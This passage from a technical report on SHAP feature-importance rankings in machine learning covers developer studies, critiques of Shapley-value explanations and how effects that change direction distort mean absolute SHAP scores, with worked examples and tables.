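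For comparing two groups, SHAP also has a plot that subtracts one group's mean SHAP value from the other's, with the signs kept. The exact sum for each row carries over to the groups. If $\bar\phi_i^{A}$ and $\bar f^{A}$ are the mean SHAP value of feature $i$ and the mean prediction in group A, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\bar\phi_i^{A}-\bar\phi_i^{B}\right)=\bar f^{A}-\bar f^{B}.$$

If a model gives men higher scores than women on average, the plot divides that gap among the features. The documentation recommends the plot for fairness metrics of this kind.

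When the groups to compare aren't known in advance, clustering people by their SHAP values can find them. Lundberg and colleagues did this with their mortality data and obtained groups with similar risk for similar reasons. Unlike the raw data, SHAP values share one unit, and clustering on them gives little weight to features that hardly affect the prediction. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) does the same with simulated data and finds two subgroups within a single class. In one, the first feature has positive SHAP values and the second has negative ones, while in the other the signs are reversed. Mean absolute SHAP values for the whole class would not reveal this split.

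### How developers used four rankings

Seven of the ten developers took part in a second study by Okeson and colleagues. In interviews of about an hour, each developer worked through two notebooks about the same model. One contained the usual bar chart, a beeswarm plot and dependence plots. The other added bar charts for the three alternative statistics. Four developers saw the census model and three saw the mortality model. For each notebook, the researchers asked what the model had learned, how the developers would explain it to someone outside the field and what they would do next to debug it.

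When they saw only the usual ranking, most developers described the model by a few top-ranked features. After they saw four rankings, they began to doubt those descriptions. One said, "I'm not sure which one to trust". The researchers had hoped for this reaction because they thought the single ranking made people overconfident. But the study did not test whether the developers understood the model better, and lower confidence is an improvement only if the developers had been too confident before. The beeswarm plot in the first notebook already contained much of the information, but one developer said the extra bar charts condensed it into a form that was much easier to read.

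Disagreements between the charts helped with debugging. Five of the seven developers talked about looking for features whose position changed from one chart to another. One of them traced the high rank of capital gain to outliers. Another looked more closely at diastolic blood pressure after seeing the top-three chart and found patients with readings below 20, which are hardly realistic. The developer suspected missing values or input errors.

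Three developers, two of them among those five, looked for agreement between the charts and trusted a feature more if it ranked high in all of them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four charts summarise the same SHAP values from the same model and can agree perfectly even if a retrained model would produce a different order. Yasodhara, Asgarian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Trustworthiness of Tree Ensemble Explainability Methods*, trained pairs of models on a table of 517 forest fires, one on the original data and one on data with a little added noise. The correlation between the two SHAP rankings in each pair averaged only about 0.5. According to *φ-Table* (2025), the common global report still leaves out uncertainty, stability and the direction of effects.

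Yasodhara and colleagues also report that SHAP ranked the right feature first in only half of their simulations with five features. That result is less damaging than it sounds, because they treated the size of each feature's coefficient as its true importance. About half of their features were yes-or-no variables, whose mean absolute SHAP value also depends on how common a "yes" is. For the same coefficient, an evenly split yes-or-no feature has twice the mean absolute SHAP value of a feature spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so even perfectly calculated SHAP values would sometimes rank features differently from their coefficients.

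The interview study had only seven participants, all experienced users of explanation tools. Everyone saw the single ranking first, so some of the change in their answers may have come from spending longer with the model. The second notebook also suggested uses for each statistic, which the developers generally followed. Okeson and colleagues add that their two datasets had fewer features than many real datasets.

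The developers' most common objection was that comparing four rankings takes time. One admitted that people in industry are often short of time and might easily skip the extra charts. Okeson and colleagues reply that the developers were seeing the charts for the first time and may have overestimated the effort, but they have no measurements to show this. Reading every dependence plot would take even longer, since a model with hundreds of features has hundreds of plots. Software could reduce the work by computing all four rankings and listing only the features whose positions differ most. Most of the developers said they would look at those features first.

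## The case against using Shapley values as explanations

Okeson and colleagues accept SHAP values but object to summarising them with a single average, while other critics object to the values themselves. If a SHAP value misrepresents a feature's part in a prediction, an analyst can't fix that by choosing a different summary.

### Additivity

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the axioms behind the Shapley value do not match what people want from an explanation. They start from the standard axioms of game theory. These differ from Lundberg and Lee's list, but for a rule that shares out the whole payoff they lead to the same formula:

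- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every group get equal values.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one game is the sum of two others, a feature's value in it is the sum of its values in the two.

The first two axioms are easy to accept, but additivity is harder to defend because it isn't clear what the sum of two games means for someone who wants one prediction explained. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

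Without additivity, other rules are possible, such as one that gives dummy features zero and splits the payoff equally among the rest. This rule is useless for a linear model because it gives a feature that moves the prediction by 100 the same value as one that moves it by 0.01. Additivity excludes the rule, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values agree with intuition when the model is a sum.

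Their objection concerns models that are not sums. Take a product of independent features that all average zero:

$$f(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_d$$

The product of all $d$ features is a single interaction, which SHAP splits evenly, so each feature gets $f(x)/d$. With two features whose values are 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Yet adding 1 to the first feature raises the prediction only to 1.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it to 11. Kumar and colleagues conclude that, for a user who wants to know which change to the data would move the prediction most, SHAP values are as uninformative here as the equal split is for a linear model. All the features also tie in the global ranking, because each one's mean absolute SHAP value is the average of $|f(x)|$ divided by $d$.

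A defender of Shapley values can answer that a tie is correct. No feature in the product has any effect on average without the others, and doubling any one of them doubles the prediction. Adding 1 is also a much bigger change for a feature that varies by tenths than for one that varies by tens. Still, the example proves that SHAP values don't measure sensitivity, and people who read them that way will draw wrong conclusions.

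### What people want from an explanation

Kumar and colleagues then consider three reasons people demand explanations, which they take from the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas. People feel entitled to reasons for decisions about them, want to know how to get a different result, and want to debate whether a model's rules are acceptable.

People usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP also makes such a comparison, but with the average prediction, which may be a score that nobody receives. It also averages over every possible group of known features, whereas people pick out a few contrasts that matter. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings if the temperature is right and they have at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary.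 Kumar and colleagues say that dividing the credit among all three causes conflicts with this preference.

The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because Shapley's formula still ranks the temperature first. If a group of causes is worth 1 when it is enough to produce long wings and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6.

SHAP does worse as a guide to action. In another of their examples the model has one feature, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

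$$f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$$

The average prediction is 0. A person with $x=1$ has a prediction of 2, the highest possible, so the SHAP value of $x$ is 2. This person might see the large positive value and try to raise $x$ further above average, but at $x=2$ the prediction falls to 1. Comparing the person with someone who got a desirable result, instead of with the average, doesn't solve the problem when there are several features, because changing one feature alone is only one of the many comparisons that go into its SHAP value.

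Kumar and colleagues rely on studies of users to assess whether Shapley values help people judge if a model is acceptable. In one, many data scientists misunderstood the output of the SHAP package but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In another, which concerned feature importance in general, managers declared a model useful because its top features matched their business intuition. A third found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. The developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed used the ranking to check that a model relied on the features they expected. These findings cast doubt on that practice, because a flawed model can pass the check.

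The user studies are evidence about how people read SHAP values, which better charts or training might change. They do not test the axioms. Kumar and colleagues still accept Shapley values in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation, and they allow that the values may help people decide what to investigate.

### Irrelevant features with large SHAP values

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes the stronger claim that SHAP values can incorrectly indicate which features matter to a prediction, even when they are computed exactly. The argument depends on a definition of relevance from logic. For a given row, a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the row's values guarantees the model's prediction for that row, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it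 insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by the same researchers, gives a function of four features, each equal to 0 or 1. It returns 1 if $x_4=1$ and exactly two of the other three features are 1. Three of the 16 possible rows meet this condition: (0,1,1,1), (1,0,1,1) and (1,1,0,1). The row to explain is (1,1,1,1), for which the function returns 0.

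If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are fixed at 1, the function returns 0 whether $x_4$ is 0 or 1. Every sufficient set must include all three, because changing any one of them to 0 changes the result to 1. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore $\{x_1,x_2,x_3\}$, and $x_4$ is irrelevant.

To compute the SHAP values, let all 16 rows be equally common. The features are then independent, so the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP makes no difference. The first three features play identical roles, which means that $v(S)$ depends only on how many of them are known and on whether $x_4$ is known:

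| Known among $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | $v$ without $x_4$ | $v$ with $x_4$ | Change from adding $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the features arrive in random order, $x_4$ is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its SHAP value is the unweighted average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.172. The four SHAP values must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, $0-3/16$. The other three features split the remainder equally, at −23/192 or about −0.120 each, so the irrelevant feature $x_4$ has the largest absolute SHAP value.

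Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for every number of features from four upwards. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 1.9% of them, an irrelevant feature had the largest absolute Shapley value for at least one row. In 62%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one row. Each function has 16 rows, and as shares of all rows the figures are much lower, about 0.16% and 10%. Trained models are also not a random sample of these functions, so these percentages don't measure how common the problem is in practice.

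A natural reply is that relevance concerns what guarantees the prediction, while a SHAP value measures how the expected prediction changes as features become known. In the example, learning that $x_4=1$ doubles the expected result from 3/16 to 3/8, because the function can never return 1 when $x_4=0$. The values of the other features then bring the result down to 0. The example also does not violate the dummy axiom, since knowing $x_4$ often changes $v(S)$.

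Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) answer this reply in a follow-up paper, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, by arguing that irrelevant features are also unnecessary for changing a prediction. An irrelevant feature never appears in a smallest set of features whose alteration produces a different result. In the example, changing any one of the first three features is enough, and changing $x_4$ does nothing. This makes relevance more intuitive but doesn't support it independently, because they prove that a feature appears in some such set exactly when it is relevant. People who want to know what would have to change should prefer relevance to SHAP values, but those who ask why a score is above or below average have no reason to.

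Critics have a better case against the way people describe SHAP. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a claim from an influential early paper on Shapley explanations, that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get zero. A reader would naturally take "the prediction" to mean the one being explained, and on that reading the claim is false.

### Changing the value function

The same group later concluded that the fault lies in the value function, not in Shapley's formula. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, replace the average prediction with a test of sufficiency:

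$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For models that predict a number, "guarantees" means keeping the prediction within a tolerance the user chooses. With this value function, a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the row (1,1,1,1), each of the first three features gets 1/3 and $x_4$ gets 0.

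The repair matters less for a global ranking of this function. Computing both scores for all 16 rows and averaging them gives:

| Feature | SHAP value in row (1,1,1,1) | Repaired score in that row | Mean absolute SHAP value, all rows | Mean repaired score, all rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ (each) | −0.120 | 0.333 | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| $x_4$ | 0.172 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.438 |

Both averages rank $x_4$ first, at about twice the value of the next feature. $x_4$ is irrelevant in only five of the 16 rows, and it determines the result by itself in the eight rows where it equals 0. The counterexample is a serious problem for explaining a single row, but here the problem does not extend to the ranking.

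A relevant feature can also get a SHAP value of zero. Létoffé and colleagues use a small regression tree that returns 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it returns 3/2 if $x_2=1$ and −1/2 if $x_2=0$. In the row (1,1), $x_1$ alone guarantees the prediction. But adding $x_1$ before $x_2$ raises the expected prediction from 3/4 to 1, and adding it after $x_2$ lowers it from 5/4 to 1. The two changes cancel, so $x_1$ gets zero and $x_2$ gets 1/4. Again the average over rows is less misleading, because the mean absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ is 1/4 when all four rows are equally common. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, find similar cancellation in a continuous model with real-valued features.

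The repaired scores also have drawbacks. Because they are never negative and always add up to 1, they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, or by how much. The test is also very strict, since a set of features that fixes the prediction for all but one of a million inputs gets no credit. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the scores is NP-hard even for some classes of Boolean circuits whose ordinary SHAP values are quick to compute.

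Their software, nuSHAP, avoids much of this difficulty by testing sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data. In the 2026 paper they compared nuSHAP's and SHAP's rankings of the top five features for individual predictions on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top places. The average overlap was 0.84 for a dataset on iris flowers, about 0.7 for another, and below 0.55 for the remaining nine, including zero for images of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the first two datasets but fair for several others. The choice of question clearly matters in practice, but the comparison can show that SHAP's rankings are wrong only if one already accepts sufficiency as the standard.

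### What a recipient can infer

Suppose a bank gives a loan applicant her score and the exact interventional SHAP values for it. She knows the type of model, but not the model itself. Günther and colleagues ask whether she can use the SHAP values to learn anything about how the model scores other people that she couldn't learn from her own score alone.

Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of models that she considers possible, and $x_0$ her own row. $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ contains the models in $\mathcal F$ that give $x_0$ the score she received. $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ contains those that also give $x_0$ the same SHAP values. Now draw a random set $R$ of $n$ other rows, and write $\mathcal F|_R$ for all the combinations of predictions that models in $\mathcal F$ can make on them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough $n$,

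$$\Pr\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_R\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_R\bigr)>0 .$$

The SHAP values must have some chance of ruling out at least one combination of predictions that the score left open. Günther and colleagues regard this weak requirement as necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient.

Interventional SHAP fails the test when $\mathcal F$ contains decision trees of unlimited depth. When at least one feature is known, the value function runs the model only on inputs that share a feature value with $x_0$. When no features are known, it uses the model's overall average. The theorem assumes that the features are continuous, so a randomly drawn row almost never shares an exact value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can therefore put a small box around each row in $R$ that avoids all the inputs sharing a value with $x_0$, and return any prediction inside the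 box. It can then adjust its output elsewhere to restore the overall average. The applicant's score and SHAP values stay the same, whatever the model predicts for the other people.

The result holds even for additive models whose terms are trees of unlimited depth. SHAP recovers each term of an additive model exactly, but only at the applicant's own value. If the curve can jump anywhere, you can't infer what an income of $40,001 contributes from what $40,000 contributes.

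If the applicant knows that the model is a single tree with at most $K$ levels of splits, SHAP becomes informative. Such a tree has at most $2^K$ leaves. Once the rows in $R$ use up all of them, no spare leaf is left for adjusting the tree's SHAP values, so some combinations of predictions become impossible. Every trained tree has a finite depth, but this argument applies only if the applicant knows a limit on it. Even then, SHAP may be only slightly informative, since the argument needs about a million rows for a depth of 20. The theorem also doesn't cover ensembles, which add up many trees.

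### From one explanation to an average

Günther and colleagues prove that the problem remains when the recipient sees any finite number of explanations. A deep tree can match the predictions and SHAP values of 1,000 rows and still predict anything on new ones. Günther and colleagues mention average SHAP values as one way people try to understand a model globally from explanations of single rows.

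Every model that matches all 1,000 sets of SHAP values also matches their mean absolute values, so the averages cannot rule out any model that the full sets allow. If the full sets rule out nothing about the new rows, a ranking based on the averages cannot rule out anything about them either.

But the theorem covers only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. People usually read an average as a statement about most rows, and such statements can still be sound. Suppose a feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the whole population is 0.01. Then at most 10% of people can have an absolute SHAP value of 0.1 or more for that feature, since otherwise the mean would be higher. A mean over a large random sample estimates the population mean, with some statistical error. This doesn't guarantee anything about a particular new row, so it doesn't count under the definition. Günther and colleagues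 leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future research.

The theorem matters least to analysts who have the model, because they can run it on any row they like. Günther and colleagues say that SHAP can still be useful for exploring data and finding bugs. They are concerned about people such as applicants and patients, who have to rely on the explanation they receive. They suggest giving these people more information, such as how complex the model is. They also cite earlier impossibility theorems by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), which show that feature attributions often fail as tests of a model's properties.

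In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed a more radical remedy. She argued that people making high-stakes decisions should stop using after-the-fact explanations, which can be "misleading and often wrong", and use models that are interpretable in themselves. A bank with an additive model could do this by publishing the curve for every feature. An applicant would then have the whole model and wouldn't need to infer it from her own SHAP values. Enouen and Liu's results suggest that simple models often lose little accuracy on tabular data, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. The curves would have to be reasonably smooth, because few people could make sense of one with thousands of jumps.

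## What the ranking shows when a feature's effect changes direction

Readers of a ranking often also want to know which way each feature pushes the prediction, but the mean absolute SHAP value leaves out the sign. If more education always raises a model's predicted income, labeling the feature "positive" is enough to give the direction. A single label isn't enough when increasing a feature raises the prediction in some ranges or contexts and lowers it in others. In some models, this change of direction also makes the score smaller than the feature's influence on individual predictions would suggest.

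### Both signs without a reversal

A feature can have both positive and negative SHAP values even if its effect never changes direction, because SHAP values measure distance from the average prediction. An analyst therefore can't use mixed signs to identify direction-changing features. Suppose a linear model adds 0.05 to the log-odds of a high income for every year of age, and the average age is 40. A 30-year-old then has a SHAP value of −0.5 for age and a 50-year-old has +0.5, although one more year has the same effect on both.

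Nearly every feature has both positive and negative SHAP values, so mixed signs don't show that a feature's effect changes direction. In the independent-feature case described earlier, each feature's SHAP values average zero, which means any feature with a mean absolute value above zero must have both. Finding a reversal requires checking whether the prediction rises or falls as the feature increases.

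### Reversal across a feature's own range

Some effects turn around at a certain value of the feature. A patient's risk, for example, may be high when body temperature is either very low or very high. A simple model with this shape has two independent features, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1^2-1)+x_2 .$$

The model is additive and both terms average zero, so the SHAP values are the terms themselves. As $x_1$ goes from −2 to 0, its SHAP value falls from 3 to −1, and by $x_1=2$ it has climbed back to 3. The mean absolute SHAP values are

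$$I_1=\mathbb{E}\,|x_1^2-1|=\frac{4e^{-1/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.97,\qquad I_2=\mathbb{E}\,|x_2|=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.80 .$$

The ranking puts $x_1$ first, but a linear regression of the predictions on the two features gives $x_1$ a coefficient of zero, because the fall in the predictions at low values of $x_1$ cancels the rise at high values.

In an additive model, the ranking doesn't show the direction of a U-shaped effect, but it doesn't understate the effect's size. If the SHAP values of $x_1$ were sorted and reassigned so that the lowest value went to the row with the lowest $x_1$, the next lowest to the next row, and so on, the new effect would rise steadily and have exactly the same mean absolute SHAP value.

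### Reversal across contexts

The direction of a feature's effect can also depend on another feature. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each equal to −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let the model be $f=x_1x_2$. Switching $x_1$ from −1 to +1 raises the prediction by 2 if $x_2=+1$ and lowers it by 2 if $x_2=-1$. Both features have the SHAP value $x_1x_2/2$, so the sign of $x_1$'s SHAP value depends on $x_2$.

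Both features score 0.5. In the simpler model $f=x_1$, switching $x_1$ also moves every prediction by 2, but $x_1$ scores 1. The scores differ because SHAP gives half of the interaction to $x_2$. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but a reader who takes the score as a measure of the effect of changing $x_1$ will underestimate that effect by half.

An interaction that changes sign doesn't always reverse the feature's effect. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) examines a random forest that predicts medical insurance charges. On its own, being a smoker raises the predicted charge by about $18,800 on average. The interaction with the person's other features adds about $7,200 for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and subtracts about $8,800 for other smokers. Smoking therefore raises the predicted charge by roughly $26,000 in the first group and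 $10,000 in the second.

### Cancellation inside the Shapley average

When a feature's effect changes direction depending on another feature, its SHAP value can be zero in rows where changing the feature would still change the prediction. In the two-feature model from the beginning of the report, $f=x_1+b\,x_1x_2$, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1(1+b\,x_2/2)$. With $b=2$, this is zero in every row where $x_2=-1$. The model's output in those rows is $-x_1$, so switching $x_1$ from −1 to +1 lowers the prediction by 2.

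Adding $x_1$ first changes the expected prediction by $+x_1$. If $x_2=-1$ is already known, adding $x_1$ changes it by $-x_1$. As in the small regression tree of the previous section, these changes cancel when they are averaged, before the absolute value is taken.

Oh calls these changes the standalone effect and the in-context effect. With only two features, the SHAP value is their average. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trace the cancellation to SHAP's value function, which can go down as well as up when another feature becomes known. This is also why the relevant features that Huang and Marques-Silva describe have a SHAP value of zero.

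Cancellation can also occur when features take more than two values. Hiabu and colleagues find it in their example from the first section, $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, when the correlation between the features is 0.3. In a row with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-0.7$, the main effect of $x_1$ contributes 0.4 and its half of the interaction contributes −0.4, so the SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero. They argue that this value is misleading even if a plot over all rows would reveal the effect of $x_1$.

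This loss also affects the ranking. In the two-feature model with $b=2$, the SHAP value of $x_1$ has size 2 in half the rows and 0 in the other half, so its score is 1. If we delete the term $x_1$ and keep only $2x_1x_2$, the score of $x_1$ is still 1, which means its main effect added nothing to the score. The table shows the results for $x_1$ at other interaction strengths.

| $b$ | Effect of $x_1$ reverses? | Mean absolute SHAP value | Mean size of in-context effect | Root-mean-square SHAP value |
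|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | No | 1 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | Yes | 2 | 4 | 2.24 |

When $b$ is between −1 and 1, increasing $x_1$ never lowers the prediction, and the usual score equals the average size of the in-context effect. Outside that range, the direction of the effect depends on $x_2$, and the score is smaller than the average in-context effect. The ratio of the two falls as $|b|$ grows, reaches one half at $|b|=2$, and stays there. A reversal across contexts can therefore make the score understate the size of the effect as well as hide its direction, whereas a U-shape in an additive model hides only the direction.

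This can change the order of the features. Adding a third independent feature, also −1 or +1, gives $f=x_1+2x_1x_2+1.2x_3$. The usual ranking puts $x_3$ first with 1.2, ahead of $x_1$ and $x_2$ with 1 each. But switching $x_1$ moves the prediction by 4 on average, compared with 2.4 for $x_3$.

Oh's simulations contain a related failure. One test function is $2x_1-3x_1x_2$, with both features spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Averaged over $x_2$, the prediction rises by 0.5 per unit of $x_1$, but at $x_2=0.9$ it falls by 0.7. The SHAP value of $x_1$ averages these two rates and falls by only 0.1 per unit. Oh trained models on noisy data from this function and tried to identify reversals in rows where $x_2$ was above 0.8. Comparing standalone with in-context effects identified all of them. On the tree models, using the ordinary SHAP value instead of the in-context effect identified only 40%,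 probably because the two rates nearly cancel when averaged.

### Scores that lose less to cancellation

Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking absolute values earlier. Write the model as a sum of pieces $m_S$, one for each group of features $S$. Their score for feature $k$ adds up the sizes of all the pieces that contain it, after dividing each piece equally among its features:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{S\ni k}\frac{1}{|S|}\,\bigl|m_S(x_S)\bigr|\Bigr].$$

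With $b=2$ this gives 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, whereas the usual scores tie at 1. However, the new score no longer describes the average size of any change in the prediction. At $b=1$ it gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5, although the in-context effect averages only 1.

Ranking features by the root mean square of their SHAP values, instead of the mean absolute value, also helps. *CIMLA* (2023), which introduces a method for inferring differential causal networks, uses this measure because it equals the size of the coefficient in a linear model with independent features of unit variance. When features are independent, the main effect and the interaction are also uncorrelated, so in the mean square, rows where they cancel balance rows where they reinforce each other. In the three-feature example, the root mean squares are 1.41 for $x_1$, 1.2 for $x_3$ and 1 for $x_2$, which puts $x_1$ first. The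 interaction still counts for only half its size, and the root mean square is sensitive to rare large values.

Amoukou and Brunel point to Shapley effects, which divide the variance of the output instead of a single prediction. No contribution is negative, because knowing one more feature can't reduce the variance that the known features explain. In the two-feature model with $b=2$, $x_1$ gets 60% of the variance and $x_2$ gets 40%. These shares have no sign, so they don't show direction either.

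An analyst can also report main effects and interactions separately. For regression models with pairwise interactions, *B-SLIM* (2026) gives a formula for the SHAP value that separates them. In the two-feature model with $b=2$, the formula gives $x_1$ a main-effect score of 1 and an interaction score of 1, and $x_2$ a main-effect score of 0 and an interaction score of 1. The interaction scores show that each feature's influence depends at least partly on context, but not which contexts reverse it.

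An analyst who knows which feature sets the context can also recover the direction by splitting the data on that feature. With $b=2$, the model is $3x_1$ for rows with $x_2=+1$ and $-x_1$ for rows with $x_2=-1$. If SHAP values are computed separately in each group, with background rows from the same group, $x_1$ gets scores of 3 and 1, and the SHAP values show that its effect runs in opposite directions. Splitting only the bar chart is not enough, because it keeps the original background, which gives scores of 2 and 0. Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, similarly groups rows in which the same features matter, then scores each feature within a group by how much worse the predictions become without it.

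### Why a signed mean does not restore the direction

Keeping the signs when averaging might seem to solve the problem. In the model $(x_1^2-1)+x_2$, however, the signed means of both features are zero, although $x_2$ always raises the prediction. For a linear model with coefficient $w_i$, the signed mean is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi_i(x^{(k)})=w_i\,(\bar x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the feature's average in the explained rows and $\mu_i$ its average in the background. If the explained rows happen to have lower values than the background, a feature that always raises the prediction gets a negative signed mean.

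This problem affects the evidence from the language-model experiment described earlier, in which each sentence's own SHAP values indicated the direction of effects better than averaged values did. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* used 32,768 features that a sparse autoencoder (a type of neural network) extracted from one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The researchers trained two classifiers on these features, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

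They explained the classifiers with SHAP and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed each time they switched off a feature. The table shows the rank correlation between signed attributions and these changes, averaged over 100 sentences, for active features only.

| Classifier | The sentence's own SHAP values | Global average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.14 | −0.31 |
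| Neural network | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The researchers conclude that averaging destroys directional information. But their global score is the mean signed SHAP value over 2,000 sentences, with 100 other sentences as background, so for the linear classifier it follows the formula above. Because both sets are random samples from the same collection, their averages differ largely by chance.

Another result in the study supports this reading. When the researchers artificially raised each of 116 features, the direction of the effects had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the linear classifier's coefficients but −0.05 with the global SHAP scores. Multiplying the coefficients by small chance differences scrambled the directional information they contained.

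In a linear classifier, no feature's effect changes direction, so reversals can't explain the loss there. The experiment is good evidence against using the signed mean as a measure of direction, but it did not test the mean absolute SHAP value. It also covered only one model, one layer and one task. Even the SHAP values for individual sentences were only weakly related to the measured effects.

A signed mean is still useful for dividing the gap between two groups' average predictions among the features, as an earlier section showed. *Asymmetric Shapley Values* (2019) describes another use, for classifiers. If SHAP explains the probability that the model gives to each row's true class, the signed mean is the feature's share of the model's gain in accuracy over a model that ignores all the features. Accuracy here means the expected accuracy when each label is drawn at random from the model's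 predicted probabilities. A positive value then means that the feature raises the probability of the true class on average, whichever class that is for each row.

### Measuring direction with a straight line

In their study of reward models, Verhoeven and colleagues report the correlation between a feature's value and its SHAP value alongside the mean absolute SHAP value. For a linear effect, the correlation is +1 or −1, so its sign gives the direction even though the signed mean is zero. The correlation is zero for $x_1$ in both $(x_1^2-1)+x_2$ and $x_1x_2$, which shows that the feature has no overall direction but doesn't distinguish a U-shaped effect from one that depends on context.

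The correlation between a feature and its SHAP values can be far from zero even when the feature's effect changes direction. Suppose a model returns $x^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. The correlation between $x$ and its SHAP value is 0.82, but the prediction falls as $x$ increases in the 16% of rows where $x$ is negative. In the two-feature model with $b=2$, the correlation for $x_1$ is 0.71, although its effect is negative in half the rows.

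*φ-Table* proposes a fuller report based on the same idea. The method selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a linear regression to the model's predictions using only those features. The report lists each feature's SHAP score next to its regression coefficient and confidence interval. It also includes the regression's fidelity, which is the share of the variance in the predictions that the regression reproduces, and a measure of how much the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the rows.

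The paper proves that a feature can have a higher SHAP score than another feature but no linear direction, meaning that its linear coefficient is zero. The proof uses the function $a(x_1^2-\mathbb{E}[x_1^2])+c\,x_2$, which includes the U-shaped model above as a special case. The result holds for $x_1$ when $a is large enough compared with $c$.

The researchers then ran 100 simulations with 2,500 rows each. Their function contained two features with linear effects, one with a symmetric curved effect and a pair that acted only through an interaction. They added a correlated proxy, a mixture of other features and a noise feature. The rank correlation between SHAP importance and the size of the coefficients averaged 0.464, and about 56% of the selected features had no clear direction. The two measures therefore differ, but the simulations can't be used to estimate how often they differ in practice,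 because the researchers built most of the features to lack a simple direction of their own.

Their results for random forests trained on seven real datasets are more useful. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, and "unclear" means that the confidence interval of a selected feature's coefficient includes zero.

| Dataset | Selected features with unclear direction | Fidelity of the linear regression |
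|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 36% | 0.40 |
| Air Quality | 19% | 0.96 |
| California Housing | 12% | 0.80 |
| Energy Efficiency | 12% | 0.93 |
| Concrete Compressive Strength | 2% | 0.61 |
| Airfoil Self-Noise | 0% | 0.64 |
| Combined Cycle Power Plant | 0% | 0.98 |

The unweighted average across the datasets is about 12%. Bike Sharing stands out because more than a third of its top features are unclear and a regression accounts for only 40% of the variance in the predictions.

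A linear coefficient can't describe a U-shape, so we can't tell from an interval around zero whether the effect changes direction, depends on context or is hard to estimate. In the California Housing example, average household occupancy ranks second by SHAP importance, but its coefficient is −0.03 with an interval from −0.12 to 0.07. Its stability score is 0.15, while the other four features in the table score at least 0.97. A few extreme districts may therefore determine the coefficient, and the effect could have the same direction in almost all the others.

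A clear coefficient doesn't rule out a reversal either, as the $x^2$ example shows. In the Airfoil data every selected feature had a clear direction, but the regression left more than a third of the variance unexplained, enough for some effects to reverse. In the power plant data the regression reproduced 98% of the variance, so any reversals must be small or rare. It helps to check the fidelity before relying on the direction column.

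*Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) reports a non-linearity score, which measures how much a feature's effect curves, and a volatility score, which measures how much the effect varies with context. Neither score alone shows that an effect reverses. In one of the paper's synthetic loan datasets, a high debt-to-income ratio harmed applications for personal loans and made no difference to those for business loans, so its effect depended strongly on context but never changed direction.

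### How often effects reverse in practice

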